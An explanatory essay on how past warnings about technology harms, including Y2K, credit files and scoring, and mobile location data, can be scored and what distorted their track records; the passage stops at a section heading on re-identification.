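# How well early warnings about technology harms have held up, and what set the accurate ones apart

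## What counts as a warning, and when it has come true

A warning about a technology is a public claim, made before a harm is widespread, that the technology will cause or enable that harm. A dismissal is a claim that the harm will not happen or will be minor. People have made both kinds of claim about information technology since at least the 1960s, when critics warned that companies would misuse the files they kept on people's credit. Later critics warned about location data, social media and biometrics (face recognition, fingerprints and other ways of identifying people by their bodies). People now make both kinds of claim about artificial intelligence (AI).

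Past warnings can help us judge new ones. If most of them came true, a new warning deserves more attention than if most came to nothing. If the accurate ones had something in common, that would be even more useful to know. Both uses require a rule for deciding when a warning has come true, and such a rule is hard to write.

### A warning with two verdicts

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, shows the difficulty. In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits. A program that read "00" as 1900 could go wrong wherever it relied on dates. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000. It expected some disruptions, perhaps significant ones, but saw no sign of a nationwide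 collapse. It feared worse disruptions abroad. It also cited a survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing about the problem.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, lists hundreds of faults from the date change, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. None caused serious disruption. The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations, and the committee judged the spending necessary. On this reading, the warning was right, and the repairs it prompted prevented the harm.

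In support of the rival reading, doubters could point to South Korea and Russia, which made few repairs, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin recalls belonging to a small group who predicted in 1999 that it would be a non-event, even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little or nothing to prepare. The group argued that for most systems it was enough to fix faults as they appeared.

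Some of the committee's own findings support Quiggin. The senators were surprised by how little went wrong abroad. Tests in late 1999 also pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and aircraft, compared with earlier projections of 2 to 3%. The committee explained the calm abroad by pointing to a burst of late repairs, pressure from multinational companies, and staff standing by to run things by hand. These explanations are plausible, but almost nobody tested them, and Quiggin complains that there is barely any serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. The record of what broke is also poor. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

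Both camps claimed to have been right, and Quiggin expects that nobody will ever settle the matter. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about how to judge a warning. Y2K was a false alarm if the only test is whether the predicted disruption happened, but it may well count as a success if the test is whether the disruption would have happened without the repairs.

### The possible outcomes

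The simplest way to score warnings is to ask whether anyone warned and whether the harm followed.

| | The harm happened | The harm did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned of it | Hit or partial hit | False alarm |
| Nobody warned, or someone dismissed the warning | Miss | Correct dismissal, or a silence that nobody records |

A hit is a warning of a harm that then happened roughly as described. A partial hit got some parts right, such as the misuse, and others wrong, such as the culprit, the scale or the date. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that did not happen, although people did little to prevent it. A miss is a harm that happened without a notable warning, or after someone had dismissed the warning. A correct dismissal is the dismissal of a harm that then did not happen, again although people did little to prevent it. One event can belong to two categories. If a company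 dismisses a critic's warning and the harm then happens, the critic has a hit and the company has a miss.

An averted harm, one that did not happen or stayed small because people acted on the warning, fits none of the table's cells. The warning is not a hit, because the predicted harm did not occur, but the danger was real, so it is not a false alarm either. The table suits weather forecasts, which do not affect the weather, whereas people issue warnings about technology to change what happens. An observer who simply fills in the table will count the most effective warnings as false alarms, and the people who dismissed them will seem to have been right because others took precautions. Newsday describes this happening with Y2K, when programmers made the repairs, little broke, and the public remembered the problem as a joke or a hoax.

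Telling an averted harm from a false alarm requires judging what would have happened without the precautions. Nobody can observe that, so the best substitute is usually a comparison with people who ignored the warning. By that test, Y2K seems to have been some of each. In large organisations whose systems depended on correct dates, programmers found and fixed many real bugs, and Quiggin accepts that this work succeeded, so that part is better described as an averted harm. The fears about embedded chips, and about small firms that made no preparations, look much more like false alarms. People who dismissed Y2K therefore deserve credit for being right about a school that did nothing and had no trouble, but the case of a bank that had spent years on repairs doesn't support them.

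In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner defined a regulatory false alarm as a case in which a government acts against a suspected risk that turns out not to exist. They required at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 to 95%, in later evidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They treated cases with weaker evidence as unresolved. This standard guards against mistaking a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety, but it also makes false alarms rare partly by definition. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of their analysis labelled highly uncertain risks as real. A warning should have to meet an equally strict standard before it counts as accurate, with documented harm rather than only a critic's continuing suspicion.

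### Scoring a warning in five parts

Most warnings contain several claims, and some can come true while others don't. It helps to separate five: what the technology will be able to do, how it will be misused, who will misuse it, who will be hurt, and on what scale and when.

In an invented case, a campaigner warns in 2005 about smart meters, which record a home's electricity use every few minutes and send the readings to the supplier. The campaigner predicts that by 2015 burglars will be hacking into the meter network to find empty houses, and that thousands of households a year will be harmed as a result. The third column shows the invented outcome.

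| Part | The warning | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Readings will show when a home is empty | They did | Right |
| Misuse | Outsiders will use the readings against the household | They did | Right |
| Who commits it | Burglars who break into the network | Insurers who bought the readings lawfully | Wrong |
| Who is hurt | Householders | Householders, whose claims the insurers refused | Right |
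| Scale and date | Thousands a year by 2015 | About 200 a year, from 2022 | Wrong |

The campaigner was right that meter data would be abused but wrong that burglars would do it, so an admirer and a critic could each defend a different single verdict. Under the five-part rule the warning is a partial hit, and the table shows where it failed. The error about the culprit matters in practice because a legislature that acted on the warning would have tightened network security without restricting the sale of readings.

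The scorer takes the warning in the words its author used at the time and marks each part right, wrong or unstated. An unstated part earns no credit. A scale counts as right if it is the correct order of magnitude, and a date if the harm arrived within a few years of it. If the harm happened, the warning is a hit when no stated part is wrong and a partial hit otherwise. If the harm did not happen and people did little about the warning, it is a false alarm. If they took substantial action, it is an averted harm, provided there is some evidence that the action made the difference, such as trouble in places that did not act. The verdict stays open if there is no such evidence or the stated date has yet to pass. The scorer treats dismissals the same way, so a dismissal that gave no reason and no date earns as little credit as an equally vague warning.

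The boundaries still require judgement. Two careful people could disagree about whether 2018 is "within a few years" of 2015, but they would know that the timing was the issue.

### What distorts a track record

A scoring rule can only be applied to warnings that are still remembered, and striking warnings are more likely to be remembered than dull ones, whether or not they were accurate. People still cite Murray Leinster's 1946 story *A Logic Named Joe*, for example, because it described home computers joined in a network. But science fiction magazines printed so many stories in those years that a few were bound to resemble something that came later.

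Vague predictions are another problem, because they cannot be proved wrong. Dan Luu graded the old predictions of well-known futurists and found John Naisbitt's too vague to score. Vague predictions are also easy to read generously. Admirers credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with foreseeing Bitcoin because he once said in an interview that the world would adopt an accounting of wealth based on energy. Luu checked the interview and found that Bitcoin does not come close to the system Fuller described.

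A claim with no deadline, or with a deadline that moves, is also hard to prove wrong, because it can always still come true. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu reports that by 2016 the date had moved from 2011 to 2029.

An accuracy percentage means very little without its grading rule, because choices like these can change the result greatly. A widely repeated tally gives Kurzweil 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as nearly correct. Luu checked the list behind that tally and arrived at 7%.

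Knowing the outcome also distorts the grader's judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to divide 100% probability among four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four had false information.

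Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four events. Each run had four possible outcomes, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than the uninformed group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, the uninformed students rated a British victory 33.8% likely, while those who had read that the British won rated it 57.2% likely. Students who read a false report of a Gurkha victory rated that outcome 38.4% likely, compared with 21.3% in the uninformed group. Those who believed the British had won also gave more weight to the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

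Trying to set aside knowledge of the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This last task is close to what a historian does when asking whether people "should have known".

Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, may describe the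 same data, because its title and result are so similar. The size of the effect with short historical passages is therefore uncertain, but there is much broader evidence for the bias itself. According to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), it had by then featured in more than 800 scholarly papers, in settings from labour disputes to medical diagnosis.

Hindsight bias can distort the scoring of old warnings in both directions. After a harm, the person who warned of it looks obviously right, and those who dismissed it look foolish or dishonest. When little goes wrong, as on New Year's Day 2000, the dismissers look wise. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect", though helping them to reconstruct the earlier point of view might do some good. That is a practical reason to score warnings in their original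 words and to read what the other side was writing in the same year.

### Lists that begin with the harm

A list of cases chosen because they ended badly is biased, however carefully each case is studied. The best-known such collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers asbestos, radiation, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and eleven other "well-known hazards". Hansen and Tickner point out that in every case, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported at the time that Y2K was one candidate they left for later study.

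Such a list can be very misleading. Suppose critics warn about 100 technologies and 20 of the warnings come true. Historians write about all 20, because the harm made them important, and about five of the 80 that came to nothing. Anyone who reads the histories will find that 20 of 25 warnings came true, or 80%, when the true rate is 20%. A writer who collects moral panics will underestimate the rate instead, because that also selects warnings by their outcome.

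The histories of credit scoring, location data, social media and biometrics have this defect. Warnings about these technologies are famous partly because harm occurred, while technologies that drew similar warnings and caused no trouble get far less attention. The share of these warnings that came true therefore can't be used as a base rate for all technologies, which would give a starting estimate of whether a warning about a new one will come true. That estimate requires a sample gathered without regard to how the cases ended. The four histories are still useful for the narrower purpose of seeing which of the five parts critics got right when harm did occur.

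## Credit files and credit scoring: warnings from the 1960s and their outcomes

The American dispute over credit files grew out of one over government statistics. In April 1965 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale reported that researchers could not get access to data the public had already paid to collect. Twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on roughly 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The committee proposed a national data centre to preserve these files and open them to researchers, and the Johnson administration took up the idea. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013) describes how the proposal failed.

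### The data centre that nobody built

Senate and House subcommittees held hearings on the plan in June and July 1966. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, accepted that the planners did not intend to compile dossiers on individuals, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". This is usually called function creep, where an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses them for another. In 1967 Gallagher listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortions from faulty machines, misuse by staff, misuse by outsiders with remote access, and breaches of the confidentiality rules.

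The planners gave reasons for dismissing these fears. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who had endorsed the centre, told Congress that a statistical system produces totals and averages, so there would be little temptation to use it to spy on individuals. Carl Kaysen, who led the government's task force, thought the dangers were too unlikely to outweigh the benefits to public policy. Herman Miller of the Census Bureau pointed out that there had never been a scandal over the misuse of census records. But Dunn admitted that his report had hardly discussed privacy, and he called this omission "a gigantic oversight".

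By 1970 the government had stopped working on the plan. The harm Gallagher feared did not happen, and Congress had acted on the warning, so this could be an averted harm. To call it one, we would need some evidence that officials would have abused the centre, and there is only a little. A Senate survey of federal agencies found more than three billion records on individuals, and in some cases the agencies' confidentiality rules were meaningless or unenforced. But the Census Bureau had been matching its records with tax and social security files since the 1950s without public scandal. We can't tell from either fact what the centre would have become, and nobody built it, so we can't judge Gallagher's warning or Kaysen's dismissal.

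Paul Baran, an engineer whose network designs helped lead to the internet, warned the 1966 hearings that even without a central archive, "a multiplicity of large, remote-access computer systems, if interconnected" could endanger privacy, according to Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* Baran also proposed remedies, which infosec-history's *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reprints. He said operators should scramble data in storage and on communication lines, arrange random outside audits, record who asked for what, and have the system alert a person to an unusual number of requests for one file or from one user.

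### The files that already existed

According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, congressional hearings on a proposed database of Americans led to the discovery that credit bureaus already had much of the population under surveillance. These companies collect information about borrowers and sell it to lenders. Weinberg (2018), in *Know Everything That Can Be Known About Everybody*, traces the business to the Mercantile Agency of 1841, which recruited local lawyers, including the young Abraham Lincoln, to report on shopkeepers who bought on credit. The reports could include personal habits. One entry from 1844 described a man as honest but complained that he was a singer, "which takes up too much of his time".

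According to Beattie's *U.S. moves to curb prying*, by 1971 the members of the credit bureaus' trade association had files on 105 million of the country's 200 million people. The largest company, Retail Credit of Atlanta, held 45 million files. Its inspectors checked bills and questioned neighbours. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported that they spent about 40 minutes on an average case, including travel and typing, and that the company tracked how often each inspector recommended a refusal. In one case an insurer refused a policy to two women who were business partners after neighbours hinted that the women were lesbians, though none of the neighbours claimed to have seen anything.

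Gallagher's subcommittee questioned the company in May 1968, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *Retail Credit Co. of Atlanta, Ga* (1968). Function creep had already begun, as federal agencies were using private files. Marotta (1973), in *Agency Access to Credit Bureau Files*, lists the FBI among the bureaus' largest customers and describes a court case in which the tax authority obtained reports from a reluctant bureau for 75 cents each. The Federal Housing Administration had private agencies look into the marriages of people applying for home loans. The 1968 article *Americans on File* quotes its explanation that divorce is a leading cause of foreclosure.

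Some historians think the campaign against the data centre made matters worse. Holt argues that Congress was so worried about the state that it left personal data to private companies, which then became far more powerful custodians than the centre would have been. *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) similarly describes others filling the gap the state left. The dates do not fit this account very well, at least for credit. Lauer notes that the first computerised credit bureau opened in Los Angeles in 1965, before the hearings began, and that its rivals quickly followed. Congress also regulated credit bureaus in 1970, four years before it passed the Privacy Act to govern federal files. Holt's argument is more convincing for the internet companies that came later, which no comparable federal law covered.

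### Westin's testimony and the Act of 1970

The bureaus' best-known critic was Alan Westin, a Columbia University professor who wrote *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). Garfinkel's *Separating Equifax from Fiction* recounts how Westin attacked Retail Credit in March 1970, both in Congress and in the *New York Times*. He said the company's files mixed facts with rumours about people's marriages, politics and sex lives, and that it gave them to almost anyone who asked. Most people could not see their own, and many did not know the files existed.

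Much of this described harm that was already happening. Westin's forecast was about computers, because Retail Credit was about to move its paper files onto them. He argued that easier access to the files would make it harder for people to escape past mistakes or start again somewhere else.

Westin was right that access would become easier, but he did not foresee that the computers he feared would help remove the gossip he objected to. In an interview with Webb-Orenstein in *Democratizing Credit*, Lauer explains that early computers had so little memory that the bureaus had to record less, and they left out details of personality and home life. Bad entries were not permanent either. Garfinkel reports that by 1995 most disappeared after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten.

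Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970, and it took effect the following April. Cardon wrote in a Federal Reserve memo, *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act*, that its general purpose was to keep reports accurate and up to date, including those on insurance and employment. A company that refused someone credit or a job because of a report now had to name the bureau that supplied it. The person could then see the file and dispute it, and the bureau had to confirm the disputed entry or delete it. Beattie pointed out that the bureau did not have to reveal its sources, so it could "confirm" a rumour by going back to the neighbour who had started it.

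Westin had wanted more, including limits on what bureaus could collect and a public agency to hear appeals. The Act and the new computers arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each did to remove rumours from the files. Some of the harm Westin warned of was probably averted, but not by the law alone. Retail Credit, which renamed itself Equifax in 1975, later hired Westin as a privacy consultant.

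### How a credit file and a credit score work

A modern credit file is mostly a record of how someone has handled debt. Lenders send account details to the bureaus every month. According to Weinberg, the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) together collect about 4.5 billion items a month. The file shows each loan and credit card, and how often the borrower paid 30, 60 or 90 days late. It also shows past addresses and the companies that have recently asked to see the file.

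A credit score reduces a borrower's credit file to a number. To build one, statisticians use a large set of old files to find which features, such as late payments or a short credit history, were associated with borrowers later falling seriously behind on their payments. They then give each feature a weight. In an invented example, a borrower starts with 600 points, gains 60 for a credit history of more than ten years and loses 90 for a recent missed payment, leaving 570. The lender can check how often past borrowers with about 570 points failed to repay. The score estimates only this risk, so it is much narrower than the rating of citizens' general conduct that many Western reports attributed to China's social credit system.

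### Paul Armer and the cashless society

On 6 February 1968, two years before the Act, the computer specialist Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation testified to a Senate subcommittee about a future in which electronic payments would replace most cash and cheques. Westin had spoken about credit bureaus earlier that morning. Armer's published testimony, *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (1968), is unusually specific about how an electronic payment system could threaten privacy.

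Armer picked out four attributes that determine the threat:

- **Share of transactions recorded.** This decides how complete a picture the records give.
- **Detail.** A paper sales slip may list what someone bought, but a snooper has to go and read it. Once the details are in a computer, anyone with access to a terminal can call them up.
- **Centralisation.** Snooping pays better when all the facts are in one place. In 1968 the government already held most of the material for a dossier on every citizen, but it was so scattered that assembling it would have been very expensive.
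- **Speed.** This matters mainly for tracking people, because information about where someone is goes out of date quickly.

In 1968 a bank's machines could read the amount and account number on a cheque, but not who received the money or why. Credit card slips had more detail, but most of it stayed on paper. Armer thought the threat would be greatest if a universal card sent the details of every purchase immediately to one central computer. He considered such a system unlikely in the near future, if ever, and wanted to know how fast the country was moving towards it.

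Sceptics said that cost would keep small purchases out of the system, since nobody would use it to buy a ten-cent candy bar if recording the transaction cost another ten cents. Armer answered that the cost of computing power was falling tenfold every four years, so a calculation that cost a dollar in 1968 would cost a tenth of a cent in 1980. The cost of a whole transaction would fall more slowly, because terminals, labour and communications were not getting cheaper as fast, but Armer thought it might well reach one cent. Once nearly all purchases went through the system, the relevant cost would be that of handling one more, which could be very small.

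He also doubted that the right to use cash would protect people who rarely used it. If a man who always paid electronically bought his wife's birthday present with cash, the unusual purchase would stand out on the monthly statement.

Armer ended his testimony by discussing a planned local data bank whose designers thought it was safe because its files contained no names. He had once surveyed salaries in the computer industry, taking great care to protect privacy. Companies punched the data onto cards without names and sent them to an accounting firm, which mixed the batches before passing them on. The cards showed little more than salary, degree field and date, and one of three regions. When Armer sorted the cards by salary and looked at the ten highest, he immediately recognized all ten people.

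This worked because he already knew a few facts about the people, and few others shared the same combination. In his second example, someone could find his own file without his name by asking a data bank for people aged 43 who lived in southern California and had received a bachelor's degree in 1946. Researchers now call this re-identification and have since done it with records of people's movements.

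| Part | What Armer said in 1968 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Recording even small purchases will become affordable | People buy snacks with cards and phones | Right |
| Misuse | People will browse records from a distance and pick out individuals in nameless files | Hackers and researchers have done both | Right |
| Who commits it | A snooper "could have been anything" | Criminals, companies and governments | Unstated |
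| Who is hurt | Anyone whose details are in the system | The same | Right |
| Scale and date | No estimate of his own; other experts' dates ran from 1975 to 2000 | Gradual growth over decades | Unstated |

Nothing in Armer's testimony is wrong, so it counts as an accurate warning. But it was a safer prediction than one with a named culprit and a date, and "anyone in the system" is hard to get wrong. The re-identification argument is the most impressive part, because Armer had tried re-identification and could explain why it worked.

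### Would the files be wrong, and would they leak?

Gallagher's 1967 list included both errors and unauthorised access. People disagreed for a long time about how common the errors were. Garfinkel reports that a 1991 study paid for by the bureaus' trade association found errors that mattered to a credit decision in fewer than 1% of files. That same year, a mortgage reporting firm found errors in 43% of the 1,500 reports it examined. The second figure included trivial mistakes such as wrong addresses, and Equifax objected that the sample was not random.

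The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 accuracy study provided stronger evidence. Its researchers helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a fifth of them had an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they could have led to worse loan terms. The warning about errors was therefore right, although errors likely to cost people money were much less common than the 43% figure suggests.

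In September 2017, Equifax announced that hackers had copied the personal information of up to 143 million people, over 40% of the US population. According to Weinberg, it included social security numbers, driver's licence numbers and payment histories. An earlier case shows what a thief can do with such information. In 1991 a car salesman in Florida obtained the credit report of a journalist with nearly the same name, opened 35 accounts and ran up $100,000 in charges. The journalist needed more than four years to sort it out. Fraud is a separate harm from exposure and much harder to count, so the 143 million figure doesn't show how many people suffered similar losses.

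Gallagher was right about the errors and remote access, but he expected them in a government archive. His warning therefore counts as a partial hit for credit files under the five-part rule.

### Would scores stand in for race?

US law forbids lenders to use race in a credit score. Critics worried that other information might act as a proxy, predicting default only because it was related to race. Congress ordered a study, which the Federal Reserve published as *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

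Researchers had struggled to study whether credit scores relied on proxies for race, because credit files do not record race. The Federal Reserve's staff combined the files of 301,536 anonymous people with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. They built their own scoring model, then re-estimated it using people of one race only. Race cannot explain who defaults in such a sample, so any feature that had merely stood in for race should have lost most of its weight. The scores hardly changed. When the staff ran the same test for age, they did find a partial proxy, the length of a person's credit history.

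The study found that Black and Hispanic people had substantially lower scores on average, but its staff lacked the data on wealth, employment and education needed to explain the whole gap. Black borrowers also fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score, so the scores did not understate their creditworthiness on average. Yet Black borrowers seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. This test also could not detect earlier unfairness, such as discrimination that had left some families with fewer savings to cover a bad month.

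A score can also be right on average for a group but imprecise for the individuals in it. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that scores were less precise for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because many had thin files with few past loans in them. A thin file makes it hard to tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals.

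This warning was also only partly right. The critics correctly predicted who would be at a disadvantage, but the best available test did not support their explanation for the racial disadvantage, which was that scores relied on proxies for race. The mistake matters for policy because removing a proxy takes information out of the score, whereas people with thin credit files need more information added.

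### Would credit checks decide who gets a job?

The 1970 Act already covered employers' use of credit checks, but the practice grew. In surveys cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *No More Credit Score*, 47% of employers used them. Politicians and community groups warned that the checks would unfairly shut out minority applicants and people in financial trouble. Washington passed the first state ban in 2007, and nine other states had followed by 2016.

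States banned employers' credit checks at different times, so economists could compare changes in hiring between states with a new ban and states without one. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers’ Credit Checks?* applied this method to a national household survey, focusing on unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. Bans raised their rate of finding jobs by about 28%, and the jobs they found lasted longer. The change for other job-seekers was small and could have been due to chance, but the result did not rule out some harm to them.

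*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that bans on employer credit checks reduced job-finding among Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary job losses among Black people who were hired by 4 points. Noise is again part of the explanation. When employers could not see credit reports, they relied more on other methods, such as interviews, and the error in those methods was about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. The bans therefore prevented Black applicants from using a clean credit report as relatively good evidence in their favour.

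The two findings can both be true because they describe different groups of people. A ban can help people with bad credit and still hurt Black applicants on average. In an invented example, 25 of 100 Black job-seekers are in financial trouble, and 20% of those 25, or five people, would normally find work. A 28% rise takes that to 6.4, a gain of 1.4 jobs. If the whole group of 100 still finds three fewer jobs, the other 75 must have lost 4.4 between them.

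*No More Credit Score* found a similar pattern with different data. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, while employers began asking for more education and experience. On balance, Black workers, people under 22 and those with middling to low scores did relatively worse. The warning correctly predicted that employers would use credit files and that this would keep some people in financial trouble out of work. The assumption that Black applicants as a group would gain if employers stopped using them was wrong, on this evidence.

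### What the critics missed

Most early critics said little about the benefits. Armer was one of the few who mentioned any, including the possibility that a well-designed computer system would protect privacy better than paper. The Federal Reserve concluded that credit had become more available over the previous quarter-century, for the population as a whole and for the main racial groups, and that scoring had probably helped. It could not say by how much, because scoring had spread so long ago that there was little left to compare it with. Scoring also replaced some personal judgement. Lauer describes credit managers who assessed applicants by their appearance and trusted their own instinct for character, which left plenty of room for prejudice. But applicants could explain an illness or a lost job to a manager, and a score does not take such explanations into account.

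The critics also expected people to suffer because the files held too much, but did not foresee the harm from files that held too little, which is now a common complaint. BIIA's *Financial Institutions Subcommittee Examines Credit Reporting and Impact on Access to Credit* reports that Roger Williams, a member of Congress, raised it at a House hearing in April 2026, arguing that rent, utility and cash-flow records can give lenders a fuller picture of a borrower. At the same hearing, Barry Loudermilk spoke of growing concern about the Fair Credit Reporting Act's liability rules. The 1970 Act, with later amendments, is still the main federal law on credit files. It lets employers use credit reports, so whether a job applicant's debts can count against them depends largely on state law.

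## Location data: from theoretical risk to a market in movements

Armer thought in 1968 that fast electronic records would matter mainly for tracking people. Three years later the law professor Arthur Miller told a Senate inquiry that people were leaving "distinctive electronic tracks in the memory of a computer", whether they knew it or not, and that these could reveal their movements and associations. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) recounts the testimony. People then left such tracks only when they did something, such as paying with a card, whereas a mobile phone leaves them for as long as it is switched on.

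### How a phone's position reaches a buyer

To provide service, a mobile carrier has to know roughly where each phone is. The phone regularly connects to the nearest cell site, and the carrier knows where its sites are, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) explains. The carrier can therefore place the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

The phone's own software is far more precise, because it combines satellite signals with nearby Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth beacons. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google's Location History logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could identify which floor of a building it was on. Over 500 million people had switched the feature on, after repeated prompts from Google. It kept running even if they deleted the app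 in which they had agreed to it.

Location data also reaches the market through advertising. When an app has space for an advert, software inside it sends a description of the user to an online exchange. The description often includes the phone's coordinates and an advertising identifier, a long code that identifies the device. The exchange passes the description to many companies, which have a fraction of a second to bid for the space. The losing bidders receive the data too, and some keep it.

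Other data brokers pay app developers to include code that reports a phone's location directly. Brokers combine these feeds and sell them to retailers, investors and government agencies. The data usually contains no names, but the place where a phone spends most nights is probably its owner's home.

### The debate over emergency calls

The first American rules on locating mobile phones were meant to help emergency callers, who often couldn't say where they were when they dialled 911 from a mobile. In June 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, adopted *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911*, which started carriers moving towards reporting callers' positions automatically.

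Privacy groups worried at first about government tracking. In September 1996 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a campaign group, celebrated when an industry standards body rejected what CDT called an FBI demand "that every cell phone double as a tracking device". CDT (1998) later objected to an FCC proposal that carriers identify the cell site at the beginning and end of every call.

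Some members of Congress were also thinking about commercial use. At a hearing in February 1999, published as the House Committee on Commerce's *The Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999), Edward Markey said that location systems did a great deal to save lives on the roads but posed significant risks to privacy, because they could track people's movements throughout society. Cliff Stearns wanted a guarantee that nobody would use the emergency technology commercially. That October, the U.S. Congress' *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999* (1999) put Markey's remedy into law, requiring carriers to get a customer's "express prior authorization" before using or disclosing the location of a call.

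The carriers' own trade association then asked the FCC to write detailed rules. EPIC, another campaign group, supported the request in *Reply Comments of Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2001), which pointed to three weaknesses in the law. Carriers might escape their duties by handing the work to other companies. Police and others could use warrants and subpoenas to obtain any location data a company stored. And the law might not cover location services run by companies that were not carriers. EPIC had evidence for the first concern, since the carrier Leap Wireless had already argued that it couldn't be held responsible for whether third parties kept the data private.

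EPIC reports that PCIA, an industry group, questioned whether privacy was an important issue and argued that new privacy-protecting technology would probably make rules unnecessary. Some companies feared that rules would hold back new services.

In 2002 the FCC refused to write location privacy rules. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC turns down CTIA's location privacy request*, the majority said that the law was already clear, that it did not want to constrain a developing market, and that it was better "to vigorously enforce the law as written". One commissioner, Michael Copps, dissented. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, he asked whether the majority meant to settle the open questions piecemeal, "after consumer privacy has been violated". He also predicted that customers would avoid location services they did not trust and that the industry would invest too little in them.

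The nearest thing to a forecast of today's market came three years later, when the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported a worry that information about people's daily habits, such as where they ate, worked and shopped, would "become a commodity for sale to advertising companies".

### The 2009 paper on locational privacy

In August 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published a much broader warning, *On Locational Privacy, and How to Avoid Losing it Forever* (Blumberg and Eckersley, 2009). The paper defined locational privacy as people's ability to move through public space without someone systematically and secretly recording their location for later use. It predicted that systems that keep such records would become part of everyday life over the next decade, including mobile phones, travel cards, road-toll devices and searches for nearby businesses.

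They accepted that people had never been invisible in public. Anyone could hire a detective to follow an enemy, but the detective cost money and the target might notice. The new systems would silently and cheaply record everybody's movements, including those of people nobody yet had a reason to follow. Others could then "query, buy or subpeona [sic]" the records, or pay a hacker to steal them. They listed what the records could reveal, such as whether someone had visited an abortion clinic, which mosque they attended and which gay bars they went to. In one example, an insurer obtains a year of a customer's movements and raises her premium, and she has no practical way to dispute its reasoning.

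Blumberg and Eckersley did not want to stop these services. They wanted engineers to build them so that no record of people's movements would exist, and they described how:

- **Bridge tolls.** A driver buys digital cash and loads it onto the toll device. Each payment carries a signature that proves the money is good but does not identify the driver.
- **Tolls that depend on the route.** The device holds a long secret list of random numbers, and at the start of the month it gives the toll authority a signed commitment to that list. On the road it broadcasts one number after another, so nobody can link the sightings into a journey. At the end of the month the driver's computer proves that she owes, say, $17, without revealing where she went. Because of the commitment, she can't leave out a bridge that she crossed.
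- **Travel passes.** A card proves that its holder has paid, but the operator can't tell who the holder is or connect one trip with the next.

They thought promises to delete data later were a poor substitute, because storage was cheap, companies had reasons to keep records, and a government could order them to do so. They also rejected the argument that worried people could opt out, since few Americans can realistically stop driving. Removing names wouldn't be enough either, because if only one person lives on a street, a nameless record from that street identifies her.

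### How many points identify a person

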